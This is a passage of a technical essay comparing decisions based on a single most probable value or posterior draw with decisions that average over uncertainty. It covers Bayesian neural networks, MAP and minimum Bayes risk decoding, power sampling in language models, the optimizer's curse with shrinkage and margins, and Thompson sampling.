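Suppose haze raises 100 such pixels to a brightness of 0.5, and each weight has a standard normal prior. In a network drawn from the posterior, these pixels add a random amount with standard deviation √(100 × 0.5²) = 5 to a neuron's input. Let the rest of the image contribute 1, and let the neuron output its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The output is 1 at the mode. Across posterior draws, it is zero 42% of the time and averages about 2.5. If the neuron passed on its input unchanged, the random amounts would cancel and the average would also be 1. Izmailov and colleagues likewise note that the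 posterior average and the mode give the same prediction in models that are linear in their parameters.

They prove that the problem extends beyond black pixels. If some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, the data do not constrain the weights in that direction, so the posterior there equals the prior. Noise does the most damage because it pushes images in these directions. Rotating or shifting an image moves it less in these directions, and posterior averages performed better on those images. On hazy or brightened digits, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an average of ten separately trained networks stayed above 90% accuracy. Lowering the temperature to 1/100 helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference overall.

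In this failure, the model contains good parameters, including the mode, but the posterior stays too wide, whereas in some other failures it narrows around a wrong value. The mode does well because the prior happens to peak at a sensible default, which is to ignore pixels that never varied in training. If the prior had peaked elsewhere, the mode would have given these pixels a fixed and arbitrary influence. Izmailov and colleagues therefore changed the prior, giving the first layer's weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This made posterior averages much more robust, although they still did worse than the mode on some corrupted images.

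Acting on a single draw would not help here, since each draw has its own random weights on the corner pixels. The result is evidence against sampling as a general precaution, and against averaging when the prior is poorly chosen for directions the data do not cover.

Sampling methods have improved since these experiments. According to Sommer and Rügamer, drawing samples after training a network now takes about as long as the training itself, down from 10 or 100 times as long. They collected examples in which averages over sampled weights matched or beat strong alternatives.

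| Network | Measure | Alternative | Average over sampled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 11 million weights | Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Image classifier, 22 million weights | Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Image classifier, 73 million weights | Log loss (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 language model, 218 million of 8 billion weights sampled | Log loss on English (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 |

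For the first two networks, the alternative to sampling was also an average, taken over separately trained networks. With sampling, the language model did slightly worse on English text but was better at recognising unfamiliar text. Sommer and Rügamer chose these cases to support an argument for sampling, so the table is better evidence of what sampling can achieve than of how it usually performs. In every row, the samples are used to compute an average.

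### The most probable translation

Once the weights are fixed, a language model computes the probability of each possible next word given the words so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in an output gives the probability of the whole output. Researchers call the search for the most probable output MAP decoding, although it involves no prior or posterior over outputs. The number of possible outputs is usually too large for an exact search, so most systems use beam search. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs, extends each by one word, and again keeps the most probable.

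Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) describe a search that always finds the model's most probable translation in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They translated 2,169 English sentences into German with each method and scored the results by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

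| Search method | BLEU | Sentences for which it missed the most probable translation |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% |
| Beam search, 10 partial translations | 30.3 | 57.7% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% |

The most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8% of the sentences. With a larger model, this fell to 25.8%. Beam search worked well because it usually failed to find the most probable translation.

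Searching for the most probable output favors short outputs because every extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one. If a model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 70%, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty string with a probability of 0.001 is more probable, although sampling from the model would produce it only about once in a thousand tries.

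Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, but Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfect model can have a bad mode if the training data are contaminated. If one in 1,000 training sentences has a blank translation by mistake, an accurate model of those data gives the empty string a probability of 0.001. They found that the most probable outputs of a given length were more fluent and relevant than the most probable output overall. Stahlberg and Byrne's results are consistent with this. On the sentences where they could run the test, exact search scored 37.9 with the length fixed to that of the human translation, compared with 37.0 for beam search.

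In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) blamed the decision rule. They drew 1,000 translations per sentence from models for German, Nepali and Sinhala, each paired with English. The samples resembled human translations in length, vocabulary and word order, while beam search translations were usually too short and less typical of the data.

The samples also showed that the models spread their probability over many translations. On new German and English text, 1,000 samples covered less than a tenth of the probability on average. On Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data, they covered less than 1%. For 87% of the Sinhala test sentences, all 1,000 translations into English were different. Depending on the language pair, the samples included an empty string for between 3% and 33% of test sentences, usually only once per sentence. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the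 most probable translation is close to arbitrary, since it holds so little of the probability.

Although samples matched the statistics of human translations as a group, a single sample could still be a poor translation. On test text in all six language directions, one random sample scored no higher than beam search, and usually much lower. Part of this loss is expected, given the earlier proof that a random choice cannot beat the best fixed one.

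### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, an older method that applies the expected-utility decision to outputs. Let u(y, h) be the usefulness of translation h when y is the right one, measured by their similarity. The learner draws S translations, y₁ to y_S, and chooses the candidate h with the highest value of

(1/S) · Σ u(yₛ, h)

The draws serve both as candidates and as stand-ins for the unknown right answer.

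Suppose a model samples five translations of a short sentence, one of them empty, and the utility is the number of words two translations share.

| Candidate | Words in common with each of the five draws | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The train leaves at noon | 5, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3.4 |
| The train departs at noon | 4, 5, 3, 3, 0 | 3.0 |
| The train leaves at midday | 4, 3, 5, 3, 0 | 3.0 |
| The coach leaves at noon | 4, 3, 3, 5, 0 | 3.0 |
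| (empty) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

All five draws are different, so counting repeats would not separate them. MBR selects the first because it is the most similar to the rest. The empty string scores zero even if it is the most probable output, and the unusual word "coach" does not change the choice. MBR averages over the draws and then optimises, rather than acting on one draw.

MBR with 30 draws per sentence gave much better translations than single samples. The scores below use METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation.

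| Test text | Beam search | One random draw | MBR | Best of the 30 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

The last column assumes that someone who knows the human translation picks the best draw, so it is an upper limit on the scores of methods that choose among 30 draws. MBR beat beam search where the models were most uncertain and lost where they had plenty of training data. MBR also requires more computation, since 30 draws need 900 comparisons.

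Under 0-1 loss, which rewards only an exact match, MBR chooses the mode. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this loss is the wrong objective for whole texts, because it treats a near-perfect answer and a useless one as equally bad. But 0-1 loss can suit a mathematics problem with one correct answer. A popular method is to have a language model solve the problem many times and take the most common final answer. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) interprets this voting as MBR with exact matching, and notes that it has given strong results in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Voting adds up the probabilities of all the solutions that lead to the same answer. The most common answer can therefore differ from the answer in the single most probable solution, just as grouping two parameter values moved the mode in the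 earlier payoff table.

MBR can also return an answer that is not among the draws. For answers with a suitable structure, such as numbers or sets, *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) calculates the best answer directly. For a number under squared-error loss, that would be the average of the draws. The paper reports better results than choosing among the draws. A learner could also average over weights and outputs together, as *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) explores.

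### Sharpened sampling from language models

In translation, high-probability outputs still do well. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that beam search with large language models was slower than sampling but gave consistently better translations. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that beam sizes of about three to five usually help, but that quality falls beyond a certain size.

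The larger change has been in reasoning. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sample from a language model's power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete output to a power α and rescales the results. Lowering the temperature of a posterior does the same to the probabilities of parameters. The usual way of lowering a language model's temperature is different because it sharpens the distribution over each next word separately.

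Suppose a reply can begin with "yes", which has one possible continuation with probability 0.4, or with "no", which has two, each with probability 0.3. With α = 4, the power distribution gives the "yes" reply a probability of

0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴) ≈ 61%

The usual method, sharpening one word at a time, compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴ at the first word, so "yes" gets only 16%. This makes the most probable reply less likely here, because the method ignores how the first word's probability will later be split among different replies.

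Sampling from the power distribution exactly would require summing over every possible output. Karan and Du instead have the model write a draft, then rewrite everything after a randomly chosen point. They accept or reject the new version using a formula that compares the probabilities of the two versions, then repeat the process. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The last row shows results for the model after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

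| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature, word by word | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling required no training and nearly matched reinforcement learning, but it generated about nine times as many words as ordinary sampling. Lowering the temperature alone gave about three-quarters of the gain in mathematics. Accuracy was highest at α = 4, so sharpening the distribution moderately worked better than pushing it further towards the mode. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) later made the method more than ten times faster while keeping the gains.

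*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common interpretation of such gains as computational and not statistical. In this view, sharpening adds no information to the model but makes it easier to draw good answers that the model already gives a fairly high probability.

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) question whether the power distribution is responsible. They found that, with realistic amounts of computation, the available methods do not come close to sampling from it. One method keeps 64 partial answers at once, but in their test the final 64 came from only six distinct beginnings. They compared this method with a simple search that writes 16 answers at low temperature and, every 64 words or so, copies the four most probable and discards the rest. On mathematics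 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.0% with the simple search and 70.6% with the more elaborate method.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution much more closely. One model that had already learned to follow instructions scored 78.4%, up from 75.4% when sampled at low temperature. But the model that had not learned to follow instructions began giving answers that were far too short, much as exact search had produced empty translations.

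An example with the empty string shows why. Suppose the empty string has a probability of 0.001 and the rest is spread evenly over 999,000 good answers, each with a probability of one in a million. Ordinary sampling returns the empty string once in 1,000 draws. With α = 4, the odds in favour of the empty string are 0.001⁴ to 999,000 × 0.000001⁴, or about a million to one. Approximate methods avoid this outcome because they rarely find the short answers, and beam search avoids it for the same reason.

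Training can still produce useful sharpening. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model on weighted candidates so that it needs only one attempt at each question. Accuracy rose by up to 23 percentage points on the same type of mathematics problems, and the method scored 2.4 points above published power sampling with 64 candidates. It added 4.4 points even for a model already trained with reinforcement learning, where lowering the temperature brought no gain. The candidates' weights come from the kind of sampler that Talwar and colleagues found inaccurate, which may be one reason the answers did not collapse.

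### When the most probable answer is correct

Sharpening can help only if probable answers tend to be correct. If the three replies above are answers to a mathematics problem and the one with probability 0.4 is correct, raising α from 1 to 4 increases the success rate from 40% to 61%. If one of the others is correct, the success rate falls from 30% to 19%.

The evidence on this conflicts. Another paper with the main title *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) infers from research on reinforcement learning that, among answers to the same question, the more probable ones are more likely to be correct. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) measured the relationship across models, tasks and sampling methods. Models were often right on the questions where their answers had a higher probability. But among repeated answers to the same question, probability was a poor guide to correctness,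 and changing the settings to produce more probable answers did not reliably improve accuracy.

Easy questions can produce the first finding without the second, because a model may give all its answers to an easy question a high probability and get most of them right. A learner choosing an answer has to compare answers to the same question, and Zenn and Geiping found that probability was little help there. Power sampling still improved results on particular models and benchmarks, but their finding makes those gains a weak basis for a general rule.

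*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) tested the same search with two different scores. When the score was the model's own probability, keeping four partial solutions instead of one made no difference for a Qwen model and lowered the accuracy of Llama and Mistral models by 5.4 and 3.9 points. When the score came from a separate network trained to judge reasoning steps, the same change improved all three models by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The paper attributes the losses to the wider search having more chances to pick a solution whose score is too high.

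## Why the option with the highest estimate disappoints

A learner who chooses the option with the highest estimated value is also acting on a peak, but over actions instead of parameters. Every estimate contains some error, and an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its value is overestimated. The chosen option is therefore worth less than its estimate on average, even when all the estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer’s Curse* (2006). Many authors call it the winner's curse, after a similar effect in auctions, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has often underestimated its costs.

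### How choosing the maximum creates a bias

Let μᵢ be the true value of option i and Vᵢ the learner's estimate of it. The estimates are unbiased, so Vᵢ averages μᵢ over repeated attempts at estimation. Call the option with the highest estimate c and the option that is truly best b. Then V_c is at least V_b, and μ_c is at most μ_b, so

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b

The right-hand side averages zero, because which option is truly best does not depend on the errors. The left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen option, therefore averages zero or more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a similar proof. The average overestimate is above zero whenever the errors sometimes give a worse option the highest estimate.

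The effect is largest when the options are equally good. In that case, if the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's average overestimate depends only on the number of options.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 40 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 200,000 | 4.5 |

With 40 options, the learner overestimates the option with the highest estimate unless all 40 errors are negative, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion.

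The chosen option disappoints less when the options' true values differ more. The next table gives results for three options whose true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ. The figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction, which fixed a simulation error that had made the overestimates in their original paper too small.

| Gap Δ between neighbouring options | Average overestimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
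|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the gap is 1, the highest estimate averages 1.22, the chosen option is worth 0.68 on average, and the best option is worth 1. The learner therefore loses an average of 0.32 by sometimes choosing the wrong option, and it also overestimates its choice by an average of 0.54. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, emphasises that the curse is an error in the forecast and not necessarily in the choice. Here the errors are all the same size, so a learner with no other information can do no better than take the highest estimate. But the forecast matters if the learner must first pay 1 for access to the three options, because an estimate of 1.22 makes access look worthwhile when the chosen option is worth only 0.68 on average.

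Averaging over many decisions does not reduce the bias. Suppose a hospital has two equally good treatments for each of 100 groups of patients, and in each group it picks the one with the higher estimated benefit. It will overestimate the benefit of the treatments it picks by 0.56 standard errors on average.

The option with the highest estimate disappoints less when the options share errors. In an example that Ben-Haim reprints from Smith and Winkler, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average. If the errors are always the same, the average is zero. If they always have opposite signs, one estimate is always too high, and the average is 1.

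*Valuing Winners* (2026) compares three definitions of the winner's curse and concludes that no single correction should be best for all of them. For example, removing the bias from an estimate tends to increase its variance, which makes it harder to show that the winner beats the existing option.

### Shrinking the estimates

Bayesian learners can correct for the curse by combining each estimate with a prior. Suppose true values vary across options with mean 0 and variance 1, and an option's estimate, x, has an error with variance s². If both distributions are normal, the posterior mean of the option's value is

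x / (1 + s²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, the noisier ones further. When some estimates are noisier than others, it can change which option has the highest estimate.

| | Estimate | True error variance | Posterior mean | Posterior mean if the learner believes A's error variance is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 3 | 9 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
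| Option B | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Option A has the higher estimate, but B is the better choice. A learner who badly underestimates the error in A's estimate chooses A, expects 2.4 and gets 0.3 on average. With the correction, the learner still chooses B as long as it believes that A's error variance is above 2, a quarter of the true value.

With the right beliefs, the posterior mean of the chosen option is unbiased. The choice depends only on the data, so once the data are in, the chosen option is fixed and its expected true value is its posterior mean, as for any other option. If 40 options have true values with variance 1 and errors with variance 1, the highest raw estimate averages 3.06. Shrinkage halves this to 1.53, which is also the average true value of the chosen option.

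In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid stated the general principle that a posterior already accounts for all the data, so it is the same whether the learner picked the option before or after seeing the results. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes an example by Stephen Senn, in which a company tests many drug compounds with an error variance of 4. If the true effects are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior mean for the best-looking compound is a fifth of its result, whether it beat one other compound or a thousand. In another case Senn describes, the number of other compounds and their average result do matter, but the fact that the compound came top still adds no information. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) likewise finds no selection bias if the learner conditions on all the results.

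### Missing results and wrong priors

*The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* recommends this Bayesian correction to remedy the curse. The proof that it works assumes that the learner uses all the results, has the right prior, knows how the errors behave and calculates the posterior exactly.

A learner who sees only the winning results can go wrong even with the right prior. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, contrast two cases from online experiments at Meta. A company that tests many different product changes, each with its own effect, can estimate the effects of the successful ones without correcting for selection, but a company that tests one change repeatedly and uses only the successful tests needs a correction. Suppose the change has no effect and the company tests it 40 times with an error variance of 1. The best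 result averages 2.16, which shrinks to 1.08, while all 40 results together would give an estimate close to zero.

The protection also disappears if the prior is nearly flat, because the posterior mean is then almost the same as the raw estimate. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) reports that Dawid blamed such failures on the prior rather than on Bayesian updating. A very wide prior implies that the options differ enormously in value, so estimation errors should rarely change which one ranks first. But if the options are actually similar in value, the ranking is mostly the result of those errors.

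The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. In simulations with a correct normal prior, Mudd and colleagues found that shrinkage removed the bias among selected experiments. But when the true effects had much heavier tails than the prior, ordinary shrinkage was less accurate than the raw estimates, because it pulled genuine large effects too far towards zero. Their alternative, hybrid shrinkage, gives each experiment its own prior variance,

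(x² + τ) / 4

where τ is the variance of effects across past experiments. A very large estimate therefore shrinks very little. They tested the method on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The average error in predicting the repeat result, in thousandths, was 1.28 for the raw estimates, 1.12 for ordinary shrinkage and 1.01 for hybrid shrinkage.

### Extreme estimates

Whether to trust large estimates this much depends on the tails of both the errors and the true values. The table below gives the posterior mean of an option's value when true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The double-exponential density falls by a constant factor with each unit of distance from zero. The Cauchy distribution, here with a scale of 1, has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite.

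| Errors in the estimates | Estimate of 3 | Estimate of 10 | Estimate of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 2 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 10.0 |
| Double-exponential, variance 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cauchy | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

With double-exponential errors, raising the assumed true value v by one unit multiplies by e the probability of the error needed to produce the estimate, as long as v stays below the estimate. For a large estimate, the posterior is therefore proportional to exp(−v²/2 + v), which is a normal distribution with mean 1. Even higher estimates provide no more evidence of a high true value. With Cauchy errors, an estimate of 30 is almost certainly the result of a large error, so the posterior mean falls back towards zero.

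The first two rows are nearly identical for an estimate of 3, so a learner that has seen only ordinary estimates could easily confuse the two error distributions. A large search turns up extreme estimates, where the difference can change which option looks best. If the errors are Cauchy but the learner assumes they are normal with variance 2, it will prefer an option with an estimate of 10 to one with an estimate of 3. It expects the first option to be worth 3.33, but that option is worth 0.20 on average and the second is worth 0.71. The learner ranks the options wrongly even though every estimate has the same error distribution.

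Swapping the two distributions gives the opposite result. If the true values are Cauchy and the errors are normal with variance 1, the average true value behind an estimate of 10 is 9.8. Hybrid shrinkage with τ = 1 would give 9.6, which is close. With normal values and Cauchy errors, the average true value behind the same estimate is 0.2. The learner needs to know which of the two distributions has the heavier tails, but most data sets contain too few extreme cases to determine this.

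### Approximate beliefs are also estimates

A real learner rarely has the correct prior and error distribution, and often cannot compute the posterior exactly. Let m be the posterior mean under the correct beliefs, and m̂ the learner's calculated estimate of it. If the errors in m̂ average zero, the earlier proof applies with m̂ in place of V and m in place of μ. A learner who picks the option with the highest m̂ will then overestimate that option's value on average, because the choice favours options whose m̂ is too high.

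This is the main objection to the claim that Bayesian reasoning removes the curse, and it seems right. The learner is still maximising a proxy, and the improvement depends on how much better this proxy is than the old one. In the example of options A and B, a learner who uses the raw estimates overestimates A by 2.7, while one who shrinks them with the wrong error variance still overestimates A by 2.1.

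The objection still applies if we add a distribution over possible priors and error sizes, because the result is another calculated average with its own errors. If the distribution makes the beliefs more accurate, it should have been part of them from the start.

A Bayesian learner never expects to be disappointed, but only because that expectation comes from the same beliefs as its estimates. Suppose options that the learner values at 2.4 repeatedly turn out to be worth 0.3. If no hypothesis in the model allows for such large errors, updating on these results may never correct the estimates. The learner could instead compare past estimates with outcomes and lower future estimates accordingly. This works for estimates similar in size to past ones, but it gives little guidance about estimates higher than any in the record, which become more common as the search widens.

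### Errors that more data cannot remove

More data did not correct the straight-line model of the earlier payoff curve. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the fitted line is very accurate at almost every dose. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line from 0 at a dose of 0 to 10 at a dose of 0.99, then falls to 0 at a dose of 1. A learner with unlimited data from evenly spread doses fits a straight line through the origin, with a slope of 9.95 and a typical error of 0.58. The line is highest at a dose of 1, where the learner expects a benefit of 9.95 but gets 0.

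Analysts often try to avoid the curse by choosing an action with one half of the data and evaluating it with the other. This removes the effect of random error, because the errors in the two halves are independent. Splitting the data makes no difference here, since both halves lead to the same line.

Bastani and colleagues show that shrinkage can also produce a stable false gain. Suppose an agency places refugees in town A or town B. A standard normal personal characteristic x changes a refugee's outcome by bx in either town, so placement makes no difference. Because almost all past refugees went to B, an analyst can estimate the effect of x in B from the data, but not how much of it is peculiar to B. Ridge regression, a method that penalises large coefficients, splits b equally between a general effect and an extra effect in B. An analyst who trusts this split would send refugees with a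 negative x to A, expecting x to harm them only half as much there. The predicted gain is about 0.2b per refugee, although the true gain is zero.

Ridge regression gives the posterior mode under a normal prior centred on zero, so a Bayesian with that prior would make the same forecast. The forecast would be right on average if the true coefficients came from the prior. It is wrong if the towns are equally good, and a second sample of the same kind would lead to the same mistake.

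To see how large the effect can be, Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee placement across 43 locations, with employment outcomes that no placement rule could improve on average. The standard method, which uses a predictive model to evaluate the placements that the same model recommends, produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for refugee placement ranged from 22% to 75%. The simulation does not prove that the published gains are false, and to support its claims, one of the research teams has since developed estimates that do not rely on a predictive model. But evaluating recommendations with a model is common. Of 55 relevant papers that Bastani and colleagues found in *Management Science*, 53 did so.

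The alternative they describe uses only past cases in which a random assignment matched the recommendation. Analysts weight each case by the inverse of its assignment probability. The resulting estimate is unbiased if they chose the recommendations using separate data, but it is very noisy when there are many possible placements.

### The most likely goal and the average goal

The learner may also be uncertain about which utility function to maximise. Each candidate function then corresponds to a parameter value. Maximising the most likely function is a plug-in decision, and maximising the probability-weighted average of the functions is the expected-utility decision.

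*When Goodharting Is Optimal* compares the two rules. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking a goal once people optimise the measure. In the paper's example, a robot can stand on a left or a right square. One utility function gives 1 for each turn on the left and the other gives 1 for each turn on the right, with probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%. The robot should stay on the left forever, although this ignores a function that is almost as likely. Both rules lead to this choice because no action satisfies both functions and the two are equally easy to satisfy.

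The rules lead to different choices when a compromise exists. If we add a square worth 0.7 under the first function and 0.5 under the second, its average value is 0.60, compared with 0.501 for the left square. A robot that averages the functions will choose the new square, while one that maximises the most likely function will still choose the left square.

Averaging requires the functions to share a common scale. If the second function counted every turn as 10 instead of 1, it would dominate the average despite being less likely. The functions should also reflect diminishing returns where these exist. If each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the robot will keep returning to both squares. The right function must also be among the candidates and must not have an unfairly low probability, for example because the prior penalises complexity. According to the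 essay, this last condition is the hardest to ensure.

Including the right function may still not be enough. Suppose every function gives scores from 0 to 1 and the right one has a probability of 0.4. An action that scores 0 on the right function and 1 on all the others averages 0.6, so it beats an action that scores 1 on the right function and 0 on the others, which averages 0.4. Functions that fit the same evidence usually agree more than this about familiar actions, but they can disagree sharply about the unfamiliar ones that a wide search uncovers.

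### Subtracting a margin

Another way to correct for the curse is to subtract k standard errors from every estimate, with a larger k when there are more options. A natural choice for k is the average overestimate in the first table, which is about 2.2 for 40 options and 4.5 for 200,000. This choice assumes that the errors are unbiased, normal and independent, that the learner knows their size, and that the options are close in value.

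If every estimate has the same standard error, subtracting the margin lowers them all equally and doesn't change which option is chosen. It can also make the forecast too low. In the earlier case of 40 options with varying true values, the highest estimate averages 3.06 and the chosen option's true value averages 1.53, but subtracting the margin gives a forecast of 0.90.

When the standard errors differ, the number of options can change which one the learner chooses. Suppose option B, with an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 1, is one of 40 options, and another is certain to be worth 0. Subtracting the margin gives B a score of −0.16, so the learner takes the certain 0 over an option worth 1.0 on average. B's posterior mean does not depend on the number of options.

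A learner can reduce this problem by counting only the options that might be the best. It discards those whose plausible range lies entirely below the leader's, recalculates the margin for those that remain, and repeats. Options with correlated errors should also count as fewer than their actual number.

Like shrinkage, the margin fails when the learner has the wrong error variance. If the learner believes that A's error variance is 0.25, A scores 1.92 with the margin for 40 options and easily beats B. Heavy tails are an even worse problem, because the largest of 40 Cauchy errors has a median of about 18, and the largest of 200,000 has a median of about 92,000. The margin is therefore most useful to a learner who knows the size and shape of the errors but has no prior it trusts.

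### Acting on one posterior draw

A learner who acts on a posterior draw still chooses the option with the highest value in that draw. An option is more likely to be chosen when its drawn value happens to be high, so the drawn value of the chosen option overstates its average value under the posterior.

With the right error variances, the posterior for A has mean 0.3 and variance 0.9, and the posterior for B has mean 1.0 and variance 0.5. A learner that draws a value for each option independently and picks the option with the higher draw will choose A 28% of the time. The higher draw averages 1.20, but the chosen option is worth 0.81 on average. A learner that uses the posterior means would choose B, expect 1.0 and get 1.0 on average. So would a learner that uses the modes, which here equal the means.

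If the learner believes that A's error variance is 0.25, a draw still favours A 95% of the time. Acting on the draw yields 0.33 on average, against 0.30 for averaging. Randomising helps slightly because it occasionally makes the learner choose B, but the winning value in the draw averages 2.42, so the disappointment is almost as large as before. Quantilizers randomise over actions directly and so limit the search, which a posterior draw does not.

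Acting on a single posterior draw becomes less reliable as the number of options grows. Suppose one option is certain to be worth 1, and 40 others have independent normal posteriors with mean 0 and variance 1. A learner that compares the options' average values takes the certain one. A learner that acts on a draw takes it only if all 40 drawn values are below 1, which happens about 0.1% of the time. Otherwise it takes an option worth 0 on average.

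## Acting on a random draw from the posterior

When a learner chooses only once, acting on a posterior draw can at best tie with the expected-utility decision. The case for it is stronger when the learner faces the same choice many times and sees the results. Random draws then lead the learner to try options it knows little about, and the information can be worth more than the rewards given up to get it. This method has good guarantees if the model is right, but if the model is wrong, the learner may settle on a bad option or switch between options forever, because its choices determine which data it sees.

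### Thompson sampling step by step

The standard setting is the multi-armed bandit. In each round, the learner chooses one of several options and sees only that option's reward. In the simplest version, each option succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. If the learner starts with a uniform prior on an option's success probability θ and sees that option succeed s times and fail f times, the posterior density of θ is proportional to θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ, and the posterior mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

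Each round of Thompson sampling has three steps:

1. Draw one success probability for each option from its posterior.
2. Take the option with the highest drawn value.
3. Observe the result and add one to that option's count of successes or failures.

A greedy learner uses the posterior mean in step 1 instead of a draw, so in each round it maximizes expected utility for that round alone. The draw in step 1 is a plausible success probability, and Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of reading it as a plausible result. If an option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, every draw for it will be close to 0.6, whereas a simulated result would be either 0 or 1.

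### How a greedy learner gets stuck

Suppose three options succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the worst one succeeds on its first two tries. Its posterior mean is now 3/4, while the mean for each untried option is 1/2. A greedy learner will keep taking the worst option unless its failures eventually equal its successes, which happens with probability (3/7)², or about 18%. Further tries make the learner more certain, correctly, that this option succeeds 70% of the time, but its estimates for the other two stay wrong because it never tests them.

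A greedy learner who breaks ties at random settles on the best option in only about 47% of runs. Thompson sampling avoids getting stuck on a worse option because it often draws high values for the untried ones. After the two early successes, it still tries one of the other options 40% of the time. When Russo and colleagues simulated this problem 10,000 times, Thompson sampling was choosing the best option by the thousandth round in the vast majority of runs.

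A learner can also explore by taking the greedy option most of the time and a completely random one otherwise, but this wastes effort on options the learner already knows to be bad. In another of their examples, the first option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 82%, 0% and 18%. Random exploration would try the second option as often as the third, although the second has almost no chance of being the best. The waste grows with the number of options. In a simulated road network with 184,756 routes, a commuter using Thompson sampling soon did nearly as well as one who knew the average travel times, while one using random exploration improved far more slowly.

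### Guarantees when the model is right

*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) shows that, with N options and T rounds, the expected regret is at most of the order of

√(N · T · ln T)

Total regret keeps growing, but regret per round falls towards zero. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million cuts the bound on regret per round by a factor of about eight.

This compares the learner with someone who knows the best option from the start. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) instead compares Thompson sampling with the best learner who starts from the same prior. It proves that Thompson sampling makes, on average, at most twice as many mistakes as any other policy, where a mistake is any round in which the learner does not take the best option. This settles a conjecture whose proposers had proved it only for two options. An early version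 of GPT-5.6 found the proof.

It is easy to see where the factor of two comes from in a single round. Let qᵢ be the posterior probability that option i is best, and q the largest of these probabilities. The lowest possible chance of a mistake is 1 − q. Thompson sampling takes option i with probability qᵢ, so its chance of a mistake is

1 − Σ qᵢ² ≤ 1 − q² = (1 − q)(1 + q) ≤ 2(1 − q)

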